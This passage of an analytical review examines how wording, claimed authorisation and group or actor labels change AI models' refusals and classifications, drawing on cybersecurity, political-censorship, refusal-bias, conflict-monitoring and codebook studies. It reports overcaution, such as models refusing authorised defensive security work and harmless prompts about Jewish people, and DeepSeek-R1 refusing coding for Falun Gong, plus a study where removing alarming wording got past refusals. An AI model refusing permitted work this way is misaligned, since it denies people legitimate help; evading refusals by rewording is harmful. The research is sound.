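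Every request came from a student who had permission to defend the system, so the researchers count every refusal as a mistake. The models refused 12.2 per cent of requests overall. Claude refused 19.5 per cent, GPT-4o 10.2 per cent and Llama 6.6 per cent.

The models refused 30.5 per cent of requests that contained a word such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", and 11.2 per cent of requests without such words. The first rate is 2.72 times the second, and the odds ratio is about 3.5. This matches the figure from the terrorism pilot only by coincidence.

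The requests in this comparison were less similar than Campbell and colleagues suggest when they call them semantically equivalent. The researchers sorted the students' own requests by whether they contained a keyword. A student who writes "payload" is probably more likely to be analysing malicious software than reading a system's activity logs. The models refused 34.3 per cent of requests about malicious software and none of those about logs, so the task may explain part of the apparent effect of the words.

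The keywords also explain only a small part of the refusals. Going by the published percentages, about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained a keyword, and the models refused about 36 of these. The models refused 291 requests in total, so nearly nine in ten refusals were of requests without a keyword.

The researchers' own analysis supports this. They trained several classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse. One used only whether a request contained keywords or a claim of authorisation. Given one refused request and one answered request, it ranked the refused one as riskier about 57 per cent of the time, little better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Another classifier, which used embeddings (numerical representations of a text's overall meaning), did so about 83 per cent of the time.

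Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models do more than detect forbidden words. They seem to refuse requests that resemble harmful ones as a whole, and an alarming word adds to the resemblance. This would explain why "system hardening", which means fixing a system's weaknesses before someone exploits them, had the highest refusal rate of any task, at 43.8 per cent. Its purpose is entirely protective, but discussing it requires describing the weaknesses. If models treat political violence in the same way, swapping "terrorist" for "militant" will often change nothing, because the rest of the request still resembles harmful ones.

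The refusal rates in this study are not directly comparable with those from other studies. Software detected refusals by searching for phrases typical of refusals, and the total includes answers that gave only generic guidance. Some of those answers would count as partial refusals or even full answers under Yadav and colleagues' four-way classification.

### Claiming to be authorised

Some of the students told the models that they were on the defending team or were taking part in an authorised competition. The models refused 21.8 per cent of the requests that contained such a claim, compared with 11.6 per cent of those that did not.

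Students may have mentioned their authorisation mainly when their requests sounded dangerous, which would produce this pattern even if the claim had no effect. The researchers therefore reworded refused requests to remove the claim and sent them again. The refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8 to 13.7 per cent.

This comparison is fairer because the task stayed the same, but it is still weak evidence. The percentages imply a fall of about eleven requests. Chatbots also do not always give the same answer to the same text, so if the researchers re-sent only refused requests, a few would probably have succeeded on the second attempt without rewording. Re-sending the original text as well would have shown how many.

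Campbell and colleagues found the highest refusal rate, 50 per cent, among requests with both a keyword and a claim of authorisation. That figure appears to rest on about ten requests, of which the models refused five. A 95 per cent interval for five out of ten runs from about 19 to 81 per cent, which includes the 28.7 per cent refusal rate for requests with a keyword and no claim.

The researchers suggest two reasons why claiming authorisation might backfire. It might signal that the request is sensitive, since people rarely explain that they have permission for something ordinary. Or the models may have learned that attackers often claim to be security researchers. Either effect would be a particular problem for AI agents that defend systems without supervision, because their instructions usually include a statement that they are authorised. A person would notice a refusal and rephrase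 the request, but an agent may not.

These results differ from those of the terrorism pilot, in which models complied more often when the request stated a respectable purpose, but the two studies made different comparisons. The pilot compared a respectable purpose with an admitted plan to cause harm, whereas the cybersecurity study compared it with no stated purpose. Both results would follow if admitting a harmful plan makes models much less likely to comply, while claiming good intentions has little effect or makes them slightly less likely to comply. The studies also used different models and subjects, so checking this explanation would require the pilot's missing compliance rate for requests with no stated purpose.

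### When the task changes as well

Yadav and colleagues wanted to know whether models refuse political requests because they are harmful or because they are political. They assembled 3,600 explicitly political prompts. Half came from tweets that Twitter had removed in Germany, France, India, Turkey and Russia, either under its own rules or because governments demanded it. The other half came from a collection of questions that are sensitive in China, which the researchers adapted to other countries. They used a language model to rewrite this material so that the sensitive issue was as explicit and direct as possible.

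The researchers then made a milder version of each prompt. They used GPT-4o to extract the topics, then put them into a fixed template asking whether the model could answer questions about them. GPT-4o refused 37.4 per cent of the explicit prompts and 7 per cent of the topic-only versions, a drop of about four-fifths. The study appeared in November 2025 and tested seven models that are now old, so its rates do not describe current ones.

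The topic-only version asks for a different task. Suppose the explicit prompt asks for a speech urging a province to break away and calling its officials traitors. The topic-only prompt would ask whether the model can answer questions about separatism and the province's government. A model can agree to that without writing the speech. A model that refused only to call people traitors, and was not especially cautious about politics, would therefore show the same fall in refusals. A better comparison would keep the task and remove the politics, such as by asking for an equally abusive speech about a football club that wants to leave its league.

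Yadav and colleagues also interpret the results inconsistently. In their introduction, they treat a fall in refusals as a sign of political censorship, but in their definitions, they count as censorship the refusals that remain when a model receives only the topic. GPT-4o's fall of 30 percentage points is poor evidence of censorship because the task changed. The remaining 7 per cent refusal rate is better evidence, since telling a user whether the model can discuss a topic does little obvious harm.

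The results for the small model Llama 3.1 8B are also hard to interpret because only 13 per cent of its answers were usable. The rest were failures, such as nonsense or repetitions of the question, which the study leaves out of the refusal rate. A model that responded to 1,000 prompts with 870 failures, 65 refusals and 65 other answers would therefore have a refusal rate of 50 per cent, despite refusing only 6.5 per cent of the prompts. The usable answers may also be unrepresentative, because a small model is more likely to give a usable answer to some kinds of prompt than to others.

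*Intent Laundering* (2026) reports that models refused most harmful requests in common safety datasets but complied with many more of them after the researchers removed the overtly alarming language. However, the rewriting changed more than labels.

Odds ratios make it possible to compare the sizes of these effects, as long as one also considers what changed in each case.

| Comparison | Rates | Difference | Odds ratio | Did the task stay the same? |
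|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Against Terrorism: harmful or research purpose | Complied with 17% or 42% | 25 points | 3.5 | Yes |
| Campbell and colleagues: without or with a keyword | Refused 11.2% or 30.5% | 19 points | 3.5 | Not reliably |
| Campbell and colleagues: without or with claimed authorisation | Refused 11.6% or 21.8% | 10 points | 2.1 | Not reliably |
| Yadav and colleagues, GPT-4o: topic only or explicit prompt | Refused 7% or 37.4% | 30 points | 7.9 | No |

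The comparison that changed the task for every prompt showed the largest effect. None of these comparisons changed only a political label. Swapping group names comes closer to doing so, but the groups may also have different records.

### When is a change of answer an error?

If a model changes its answer when a request is reworded, the change is an error only if the new wording gives no good reason for it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how strong a reason a statement provides.

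Suppose a user asks how a stadium searches visitors' bags. Most people who ask this want to know what they can bring to a match. For easy arithmetic, assume that one in 1,000 is planning an attack. The real proportion is surely much lower, since Tech Against Terrorism has documented a little over 30 public cases in which AI gave practical help with terrorism or mass violence.

Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by a likelihood ratio, the share of attackers who would make a certain statement divided by the share of other people who would make it. Few attackers would tell a chatbot their plans, but hardly anyone else would claim to have such a plan. If 5 per cent of attackers would do so, and one in 20,000 other users would as a joke or a test, the likelihood ratio is 0.05 divided by 0.00005, or 1,000. The odds become 1,000 to 999, and the probability that the user is an attacker rises from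 0.1 per cent to about 50 per cent.

A claim to be a researcher is much weaker evidence, because attackers can make it as easily as anyone else. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 if attackers make the claim half as often as other users, but it rises to 2 if they learn that the claim works and make it twice as often as other users.

| What the user says | Likelihood ratio | Probability of an attacker |
|---|---|---|
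| Nothing about the purpose | 1 (by assumption) | 0.1% |
| Admits to planning an attack | 1,000 | 50% |
| Claims to be a researcher, and attackers do so half as often as others | 0.5 | 0.05% |
| Claims to be a researcher, and attackers do so twice as often as others | 2 | 0.2% |

Whether the chatbot should answer also depends on the stakes. If helping an attacker with this question does 100 times as much harm as refusing an ordinary visitor, refusing is better once the probability that the user is an attacker exceeds about 1 per cent. At that threshold, the chatbot should answer in every row of the table except the one in which the user admits to planning an attack.

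Helping an attacker with a detailed plan to kill a crowd might do a million times as much harm as refusing someone else. The threshold would then be about one in a million, and the chatbot should refuse in every row. Claiming to be a researcher doesn't change the right answer in either case. It could do so only for a request already close to the threshold.

By this standard, the main problem in the terrorism pilot is the harmful help models gave whatever purpose the user stated, rather than the gap of 25 percentage points itself. Tech Against Terrorism judged that around a third of all answers gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search would easily find. A model should refuse requests for that kind of help with an attack regardless of the stated purpose, so the 17 and 42 per cent compliance rates both include requests that models should have refused. A developer could close the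 gap by making a model comply with 42 per cent of requests from people who admit to planning harm, but the added consistency would make the model more dangerous.

The organisation advises developers to test how models respond to changes in stated intent. Such a test is useful if it measures the level of compliance as well as the gap between different statements of intent. It also needs requests that are harmless unless the user states a harmful intent, like the one about the stadium, because a gap on those requests is a sign that the model is working properly.

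In the cybersecurity study, Campbell and colleagues know that every student had permission, so they can call each refusal a mistake. The models did not have this information. An attacker could have typed many of the same sentences, including the claim to be on the defending team, so a refusal can be wrong about the student and still be a reasonable response to the text. Refusing *more* often because of the claim is harder to defend, unless attackers make it more often than defenders do.

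Developers could make a user's claim of authorisation more informative by checking it. Campbell and colleagues point out that authorisation in real security work is explicit, auditable and tied to a person's role. Suppose a developer verified users' credentials before the conversation began, and 10 per cent of legitimate users but only 0.1 per cent of attackers could obtain them. The likelihood ratio of attackers to legitimate users would be 0.01, strong enough evidence to justify answering many requests that a model should otherwise refuse. However, a student or a freelance journalist without an institution might not be able to get the credential.

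The rest of a conversation can also reveal a user's purpose. Gizmodo describes a test in which researchers asked chatbots questions that suggested preparations for violence, and Claude refused to give practical help in 49 of 72 cases. In one conversation the user asked about revenge against bullies, then about school stabbings, then for a map of a particular school, and finally where to buy knives in the same city. Claude declined the last question and cited the earlier ones. It would presumably have answered the same question from someone buying knives for cooking, and the different treatment is justified because the earlier questions were evidence of what the user intended.

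If an evaluation contains only harmful requests, a model that tends to refuse everything can score as well as one with good judgement. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, pairs every harmful prompt in its FORTRESS benchmark with a benign one to measure over-refusal. The model should respond differently to the two prompts. Experiments on wording need both these pairs and pairs that make the same request in different words, where the answer should stay the same. A model that passes both tests is responding to what the user wants to do, not just to how the request is worded.

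Using the word "terrorists" in a request may make it slightly less likely that the user supports the armed group in question, which is the opposite of what a cautious developer would expect. Supporters tend to write about "fighters" or "the resistance", whereas critics, and many of the journalists and students who write about the group, are more likely to use the word "terrorists". If so, a model that refuses requests about "the terrorists" more often than requests about "our fighters" is stricter with the users who are slightly less likely to be supporters.

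## How much does naming a different group or actor change the outcome?

Chatbots refuse the same insulting request more often about some groups than about others. In an experiment with 41 groups, requests about Jews, Muslims, Mexicans and transgender people were among the most often refused, but replacing "Jews" with "Jewish people" made no significant difference. Researchers know much less about political labels. No published experiment appears to have compared refusals of otherwise identical requests that use the words "terrorist", "militant", "rebel" or "resistance fighter", so the evidence comes from studies of related questions.

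### Insults aimed at 41 groups

In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) took 800 harmful requests from an existing safety dataset and replaced the target of each with a blank. One template was a request for a dialogue in which the characters belittle a group. They filled each blank in turn with 21 nationalities, ten religious groups (counting atheists), five genders and five sexual orientations, and sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to three models from 2024: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B.

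The models refused most of these requests whoever the target was. In a sample of 500 answers that people checked by hand, about 86 per cent were refusals. But the rates differed between groups:

- **Religion:** All the models refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims, and least often when it was Taoists.
- **Nationality:** Mexicans were among the three most refused nationalities in every model. Americans, Canadians and the French were consistently among the least refused.
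- **Gender:** Gemini and Llama complied least when the target was transgender men or women, and most when it was men or women in general. GPT-4o showed no significant difference.
- **Sexual orientation:** All the models complied most often when the target was heterosexuals.

Cramér's V is a measure of how closely the type of answer depends on the group. It runs from 0, when every group gets the same mix of answers, to 1, when the group completely determines the answer. A model that refused 40 per cent of requests about one group and 60 per cent of an equal number about another would score 0.2. Khorramrouz and Levy's test results imply roughly these values:

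| | GPT-4o | Gemini, safety filter off | Gemini, safety filter on | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Religion | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Nationality | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.23 |

With this many prompts, chance alone would produce a value of about 0.03, so only GPT-4o's result for gender is compatible with no difference. The other values are probably less precise than they look, and some of the association may come from errors in classifying the answers. A keyword search identified most of the refusals, and each model then sorted its own remaining answers into refusals, partial refusals and compliance. The resulting labels matched human readers' labels well for refusals, but poorly for distinguishing partial refusals from full compliance.

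The researchers also combined identities, as in prompts about Mexican men. When the models refused often for one identity alone and rarely for the other, they generally refused the combination about as often as the more refused identity alone.

A rule against hatred based on religion or nationality covers all groups equally, so the models broke it more often for the groups with lower refusal rates. A policy writer could argue that propaganda against Jews or Muslims is more dangerous than propaganda against Taoists, because more people are ready to act on it. That is a reason to take extra care over some groups, but it does not justify writing the insult about the others.

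The comparison of "Jews" with "Jewish people" is the closest this study comes to a label swap, because both terms refer to the same people. The lack of a significant difference suggests that the models responded to the group rather than the word for it. Khorramrouz and Levy changed only the name, whereas the cybersecurity requests with alarming words that Campbell and colleagues studied also differed from the rest in other ways. Still, Khorramrouz and Levy tested one pair of terms, and neither term condemns the group as "terrorist" does.

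### Harmless prompts about the same groups

Extra caution about a group can also block harmless conversation about it. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models on harmful and harmless prompts. Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6 per cent of all harmless prompts in one dataset, but 16.3 per cent of those that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5 per cent of those that mentioned Latinos. A related model, Llama 3 8B, refused to respond to a user who wrote about being proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that its answer might seem discriminatory.

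Comparing refusal rates between groups can mislead when a dataset contains more toxic prompts about one group than another. Suppose a model refuses 80 per cent of toxic prompts and 5 per cent of harmless ones, whatever the group. If half the prompts about one group are toxic, the model will refuse 42.5 per cent of all prompts about that group. If a fifth of the prompts about another group are toxic, it will refuse 20 per cent. The overall rates differ even though the model treats the two groups identically.

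Al Hasan and Biswas correct for this by calculating what each group's refusal rate would be if every group had the same mix of toxic and harmless prompts. The correction changed the rates by at most 1.2 percentage points for Llama 3 8B and 2.2 points for Teuken, a European model. It does not affect the figures of 16.3 and 11.5 per cent, which already exclude toxic prompts. But the harmless prompts about Jewish people are different sentences from those about Latinos, and they may discuss more sensitive subjects. These figures are therefore weaker evidence about the effect of a group's name than the results from Khorramrouz and Levy's templates.

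### Whose human rights get a plain yes?

A model can also treat groups differently without refusing anything. In *Hedging and Non-Affirmation*, Javed, Yanni and colleagues (2026) asked seven models 23 questions about human rights, such as whether a group should have the right to own property or to be free from slavery. They asked each question about 205 identities, made up of the populations of nearly 200 states and eleven stateless groups such as Kurds, Catalans and Rohingya. The researchers expected a plain yes every time, because the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives these rights to everyone.

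The researchers counted two kinds of departure from this. An answer hedged if it mentioned an opposing view, even briefly, unless only to refute it. An answer was non-affirming if it did not amount to a yes. Two language models judged each answer, and the researchers counted a departure only when both models found one.

Gemini 2.5 Pro hedged at least once about 28.6 per cent of the identities. It hedged on six of the 23 questions each for Cuba and Singapore, and on five each for Palestine and the Sahrawis of Western Sahara. Chance cannot plausibly explain this concentration.

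The evidence for other models is weaker than Javed and colleagues suggest. They report that hedging depended significantly on identity in four of the seven models. One of the four, Claude Opus 4.1, hedged only nine times in more than 4,700 answers, twice about Israel and once each about seven other identities. They calculate a 3.6 per cent probability of a pattern at least this uneven arising by chance, but the chi-square test they used is unreliable when events are this rare. If nine hedges fell at random, at least two would land on the same identity about 16 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 hedged six times, twice about Palestine, and a repeat like that would occur by chance about 7 per cent of the time. GPT-4.1, with 25 hedges, is a borderline case.

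Javed and colleagues also conclude that a group's specific identity matters more than its characteristics, such as being stateless or living in a conflict zone. Cramér's V is above 0.2 for identity and mostly below 0.1 for the characteristics. But with more than 200 identities and 23 questions about each, chance alone produces a V of about 0.2. Identity also cannot score lower than statelessness, because a group's identity determines whether it is stateless.

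Statelessness seems to matter for some models. Claude Sonnet 4 gave 14 answers other than yes. Eight of them concerned Catalans, Basques, Baloch or Kashmiris, although stateless groups made up only about a twentieth of the identities. Some of these answers may come from a reasonable reading of the question. A model asked whether Catalans should have the right to a nationality might take the question to be about Catalan independence, on which people disagree.

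The wording of the questions also affected hedging. When the questions began with "Given their history", the share of identities about which Gemini 2.5 Flash hedged at least once rose from 2.9 to 21.3 per cent. The phrase adds no facts, but it suggests that a group's past is relevant to its rights.

### Describing the same attack in different words

Conflict monitoring is closer to the problem of terrorism than human rights questions are, because a monitor has to classify an act, while those questions name a group without saying that it has done anything. In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) gave models short descriptions of events in Nigeria and Cameroon and asked them to choose one of six categories, including "battles" and "violence against civilians". They compared the answers with classifications by ACLED, a project that records political violence around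 the world.

Four of the models were small general-purpose ones: Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B. The researchers trained two others, AfroConfliBERT and AfroConfliLLAMA, on about 81,000 African conflict events. They then edited descriptions of relatively clear-cut events and measured the flip rate. As a control, they also made irrelevant edits, such as changing "Monday" to "Tuesday". Adding up the published results for all six models gives these flip rates:

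| Edit | Nigeria | Cameroon |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant detail (control) | 4.4% | 12.2% |
| Phrase condemning the act, such as "unprovoked" | 20.2% | 17.1% |
| Phrase justifying the act, such as "in self-defense" | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| Different name for the actor | 7.2% | 8.9% |

Condemning phrases had a clear effect in Nigeria, where adding "unprovoked" flipped 21.1 per cent of the classifications and adding "using excessive force" flipped 19.3 per cent. In Cameroon neither phrase had a significant effect, partly because the models changed their answers so often after irrelevant edits. Justifying phrases made little difference in either country.

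Adding "violating human rights" flipped 66.7 per cent of the classifications in Cameroon, but this figure, the study's most striking, is also its least reliable because it represents only four cases out of six. Since the study used six models, the six cases probably all come from one event. The 95 per cent interval runs from 22 to 96 per cent. Even the Nigerian result for "unprovoked" appears to rest on only 19 events, each classified by six models.

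Most of the flips came from the general-purpose models. In Nigeria, condemning phrases changed 34.2 per cent of OLMo's classifications and 26.3 per cent of Mistral's, but only 7.9 per cent of AfroConfliBERT's and 10.5 per cent of AfroConfliLLAMA's. Neither of the last two differs significantly from that model's control. Training on thousands of classified events seems to have taught the two AfroConfli models to give more weight to what happened than to how the writer judged it.

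Some flips are reasonable, since "unprovoked" might hint that the victims were not fighting. But if a description already says that soldiers exchanged fire with insurgents, the event is a battle regardless of who started it. A flip can also correct a mistake, and the flip rate does not separate corrections from new errors.

For events in Cameroon, the researchers compared each general-purpose model's explanations before and after a flip. The explanation usually changed too, but it cited the edited words in only 8 to 18 per cent of cases, so a moderator who read only the new explanation would rarely learn that a single phrase had changed the verdict.

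Changing the actor's name had no clear effect, but the replacements that Muki and Owolabi list are all names for state forces, such as "security forces", "military personnel" and "government troops". The result suggests that models treat these terms as near-synonyms, much as they treated "Jews" and "Jewish people". It can't be used to predict the effect of replacing "soldiers" with "rebels" in the same description.

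### Soldiers and rebels

Muki and Owolabi compare state and non-state actors in another way, by checking how often each model classified their actions as violence against civilians. In Nigeria, all six models applied that category to state forces 18 to 36 percentage points less often than to non-state actors. They interpret this as a bias in favour of the state.

This gap does not by itself show bias, because the two sides may have done different things. If 30 of 100 recorded army actions and 60 of 100 recorded rebel actions were attacks on civilians, a classifier that made no mistakes would still show a gap of 30 percentage points.

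The study's figures suggest that much of the Nigerian gap is of this kind. AfroConfliBERT agreed with ACLED on 97.2 per cent of 1,000 events, half involving state actors and half non-state actors, so it made 28 errors. Even if all 28 widened the gap, they would account for less than six of its 31 points. ACLED's classifications must therefore differ by at least 25 points between state and non-state actors. Gemma's gap is smaller, at 18 points, but only because of its mistakes, as it agreed with ACLED on just 65 per cent of events.

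A better test compares events that ACLED put in the same category. Among real attacks on civilians, it measures whether the model recognised those by state forces as often as those by armed groups. Among other events, it measures whether the model wrongly reported an attack on civilians equally often for both kinds of actor. The table gives the differences for Nigeria in percentage points. A negative number means a lower rate for state forces, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference in error rates.

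| Model | All events: classified as attacks on civilians | Real attacks: correctly recognised | Other events: wrongly classified as attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AfroConfliBERT | −30.7 | −4.0 | −0.6 |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | −31.7 | −6.6* | −0.8 |
| Gemma | −18.2 | −1.2 | +2.6 |
| Llama | −36.4 | 0.0 | −17.7* |
| Mistral | −32.3 | −22.5* | −5.3* |
| OLMo | −32.7 | −12.5* | −7.3* |

By this test, Mistral and OLMo were biased towards state forces. They missed more of the state's attacks on civilians and wrongly flagged armed groups more often. Llama identified both sides' attacks equally well but wrongly flagged armed groups much more often than state forces. Gemma showed no significant difference between the two.

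The pattern was less consistent in Cameroon. OLMo recognised attacks by state forces 8.9 points more often than attacks by armed groups, and AfroConfliBERT wrongly accused state forces 8.4 points more often. A general bias in favour of governments would not produce these results.

Even this comparison does not isolate the effect of the actor's name. Reports of army abuses may mention a military operation, which makes them harder to distinguish from reports of battles than reports of a village raid are. Ruling that out would require changing only the actor within the same description.

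The general-purpose models also tended to classify too many events as violence against civilians. Gemma gave that label to 18.3 per cent of battles in Cameroon, but never classified an attack on civilians as a battle. If a company used such a model to enforce a rule against terrorism that exempts attacks on soldiers, the model could often apply the rule to battles that should be exempt.

### Writing software for a banned group

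The closest published test of how a group's political status affects refusals used programming tasks. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), CrowdStrike gave models the same 50 tasks but changed whom the software was for. Some prompts said the customer was "run by the Falun Gong", a spiritual movement that China bans, and others named Uyghurs or the Islamic State. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 refused 45 per cent of the Falun Gong requests, while Western models almost always wrote the code.

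DeepSeek-R1 often planned a full solution before refusing. Its written reasoning described Falun Gong as "a sensitive group" and helping as something that "might be against policies". CrowdStrike ran the model without an external filter, so the refusals came from the model itself. The model appears to have learned to treat the name much like one on a list of banned groups.

CrowdStrike does not give a refusal rate for the Islamic State for comparison. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports only that code for a system said to belong to the group contained nearly twice as many flaws as usual. There is good reason for a model to treat this customer differently, since building software for the Islamic State would help a terrorist organisation under American, British and UN listings. Whether there is good reason to treat Falun Gong differently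 depends on whose law the developer follows, so refusing a customer because of its name can be legitimate in one country and a sign of political bias in another.

The code quality results warrant more caution than the refusal rate. DeepSeek-R1 wrote seriously insecure code 19 per cent of the time when the prompt named no customer or place, and 27.2 per cent of the time when the software was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike tested 121 combinations of customer and place, with 250 answers for each, so chance would probably produce a few gaps of that size. Lawfare also suspected the company of selecting its most striking results. But chance could not plausibly explain a refusal rate of 45 per cent on tasks that other models almost always completed.

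### The missing test of "terrorist" against "militant"

These studies suggest two predictions for political labels. If a model treats "terrorists" and "militants" as two names for the same people, swapping them should change little, as with "Jews" and "Jewish people". If it treats "terrorists" as a judgment on what those people did, the effect could be closer to that of "unprovoked", which raised the flip rate in Nigeria almost fivefold. "Terrorists" both names a group and judges its actions, so neither result can replace a direct test.

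Such a test would be simple to run. A researcher could write requests about an unnamed armed group, state whom it attacks, and send each request five times, calling the group "terrorists", "militants", "rebels", "resistance fighters" or just an "armed group". The group should be unnamed because a name like Hamas carries associations that could hide the effect of the label. The tasks should include harmless ones, such as correcting the grammar of a press release, because a model should refuse to help with an attack whatever the group is called.

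The test would need to be larger than most of those described here. A researcher who used different requests for each label would need about 1,100 per label to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 20 to 25 per cent. Using the same requests for every label would usually reduce that number.

### How people react to the label

Baele and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on people in *What Does the "Terrorist" Label Really Do?* They randomly assigned 481 participants to read one of three press articles about a street shooting. The articles described the shooting identically, but one called the attacker a "terrorist", another a "shooter" and the third an "Islamist". Participants then answered questions about how they saw the security situation and which security policies they preferred.

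Both "terrorist" and "Islamist" very strongly affected perceptions and policy preferences. Because of random assignment, participants who read "terrorist" and those who read "shooter" differed only by chance before they saw the article. This makes the result better evidence about labels than a comparison of real news articles, in which journalists may use "terrorist" mainly for deadlier attacks.

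Some of this reaction may be reasonable, because "terrorist" implies a political motive and "Islamist" an ideology, while "shooter" implies neither. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of the information in the label and the condemnation it expresses. Stating the attacker's motive and any group links in the article would help separate the two effects.

The finding matters for chatbots because people write the news articles that models learn from and label many of the training examples. If "terrorist" makes an annotator judge a request more harshly, the model may learn to do the same, even if all the annotators agree on what terrorism is. Models may react to the word more or less strongly than people do. A researcher could test this by giving a chatbot the three articles and asking it the same questions as the participants.

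## Does defining the contested term in the rule make models consistent?

Defining the term in the rule helps, but only to a degree. With detailed definitions, recent models agree with human coders about as often as the coders agree with one another. But small older models often relied on a category's name instead of its definition. No published experiment appears to test whether a definition stops a model from reacting to the label in a user's request.

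### How raters turn words into labels

Most tests of definitions compare a model's answers with labels that people chose, so the results depend on how those people understood the words. For example, *Predicting the descent into extremism and terrorism* (Lane, Holmes and colleagues, 2025) uses 839 quotations by 48 people, including terrorists, extremists, politicians and Muslim campaigners against violence. Three raters from one team sorted the quotations without knowing who had said them. Their combined ratings labelled 681 quotations "centrist", 130 "extremist" and 28 "terrorist".

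The raters' definition of an extremist was "someone with vocal opposition to fundamental values including democracy". Elsewhere in the paper, extremist views are ones that "could incite violence". A pacifist who wants an absolute monarchy instead of elections opposes democracy but incites nobody, and so fits the first definition but not the second. The raters' definitions also describe kinds of people, although the raters had to classify single statements.

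Lane and colleagues do not report how often the three raters agreed. A simple percentage would not have been very informative, because only 3 per cent of quotations were in the smallest category, "terrorist". A rater who never used that label would still have matched the final decision on whether to apply it 97 per cent of the time.

The researchers then trained a classifier on these labels. It detected 97 per cent of the terrorist quotations and correctly labelled 95 per cent of the others as not terrorist. Because there were far more of the others, these rates imply about 27 correct detections and 41 false alarms. The classifier may have learned topics as well as attitudes. The words most typical of "centrist" quotations mainly concerned British politics, while those typical of "extremist" ones included swear words, religious terms and references to American politics.

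Three colleagues may share assumptions that other people reject. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked people with different politics and backgrounds to rate the toxicity of online posts. More conservative participants, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts as toxic if they were in African American English, a dialect many Black Americans speak. A company that hired a politically different group of annotators could therefore get a different boundary for "hate" from the same posts.

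Taking a majority vote hides this disagreement without removing it. Suppose 60 per cent of potential annotators would call a post hateful. If a company picks three of them at random, the majority will call it hateful about 65 per cent of the time and not hateful about 35 per cent of the time. The model then learns the majority's label as if it were a fact about the post.

### Three kinds of consistency

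A developer who wants a model to be consistent could be aiming for any of three things:

- **Agreement with annotators:** The model gives the same verdicts as the people who labelled the examples.
- **Fidelity to the definition:** The model gives the verdict that follows from the written rule.
- **Stability under a label swap:** The model gives the same verdict when the label changes and the described act does not.

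Suppose a rule defines terrorism as deliberate political violence against civilians. The annotators still label the bombing of an army barracks as terrorism because they normally use the word that way. A researcher gives each of three models two descriptions of the bombing, one calling the bombers "terrorists" and the other calling them "fighters".

| | Verdict on "terrorists" | Verdict on "fighters" | Agrees with annotators? | Follows the definition? | Stable? |
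|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Terrorism | Terrorism | Yes | No | Yes |
| Model B | Not terrorism | Not terrorism | No | Yes | Yes |
| Model C | Terrorism | Not terrorism | Half the time | Half the time | No |

If the described facts settle the case under the definition, a model that always follows the definition is stable. A model can also be stable without following the definition, for example by calling every text terrorism, which would make it useless.

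Researchers mostly measure agreement with annotators, because the labels already exist. Fidelity to the definition is harder to measure, because someone has to decide what it implies for each case, and people can disagree about that too.

### Following the definition or the name

Halterman and Keith (2024) tested fidelity more directly in *Codebook LLMs*. Political scientists give the people who classify their texts a codebook, which defines each category and explains how to handle difficult cases. The definitions often differ from ordinary usage and from one codebook to another. For instance, one American project counts rallies in support of a person or issue as protests, while another excludes gatherings in support of a person or policy.

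Halterman and Keith asked two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to classify short reports of events using a codebook for political violence in Pakistan. The codebook defined twelve categories, including terrorism, riot and assassination. In one test, they replaced the category names with uninformative ones such as "LABEL_1" and kept the definitions. In another, they shuffled the names, so that the word "terrorism" might appear above the definition of a riot. A model that followed the definitions would have been just as accurate in both tests as with the original names, but both models did worse.

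This label swap in the rule itself shows that the names influenced the verdicts. The shuffled names are a harsh test, because people would probably also make mistakes if "terrorism" were defined as a riot. The neutral names are a fairer test, because "LABEL_1" doesn't conflict with the definition.

Other tests on the same codebook produced similar results. The researchers added a rule that a category did not apply if the text discussed an elephant, then added a sentence about elephants to some texts. The models often failed to apply the exception correctly. When the researchers removed the examples and clarifications, Mistral matched the human labels better with the category names alone than with the names and their one-sentence definitions.

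In Halterman and Keith's study, training on about 21,000 labelled events raised Mistral's F1 score from 0.53 to 0.82. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a category's cases that a model finds with the share of its detections that are correct. The trained model agreed more closely with the annotators, but it may have learned their habits from the examples rather than started to follow the definitions.

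Halterman and Keith changed the names in the rule rather than in the request, where a user would change them. Testing whether a definition reduces the effect of a user's choice of label would require four versions of each case, with "terrorists" or "fighters" in the request and with or without a definition in the rule. If switching labels changed 15 per cent of verdicts without the definition and 5 per cent with it, the definition would have removed two-thirds of the effect.

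### A legal definition of terrorism, with examples

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, gave the same Pakistan codebook to much newer models. The codebook uses the definition of terrorism in Title 22 of the US Code, which requires a political motive and noncombatant targets. It also gives examples. An attempt to blow up a gas pipeline counts as terrorism, for instance, but an attack on a police checkpoint does not if the checkpoint was the main target, even if the attack harms civilians.

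The three researchers and 13 models each classified 100 events. Nakamura and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when coders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. GPT-5.5 scored 0.64 against the original labels and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.67, while the researchers averaged 0.46. These figures cover all twelve categories, so they don't measure how well anyone applied the definition of terrorism.

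The annotators who created the original dataset also wrote the summaries given to the models. An annotator who had decided that an event was terrorism may have described it in words that suggested as much, which could have helped the models match the label. The dataset also dates from 2015, so parts of it may have been in the training data of newer models.

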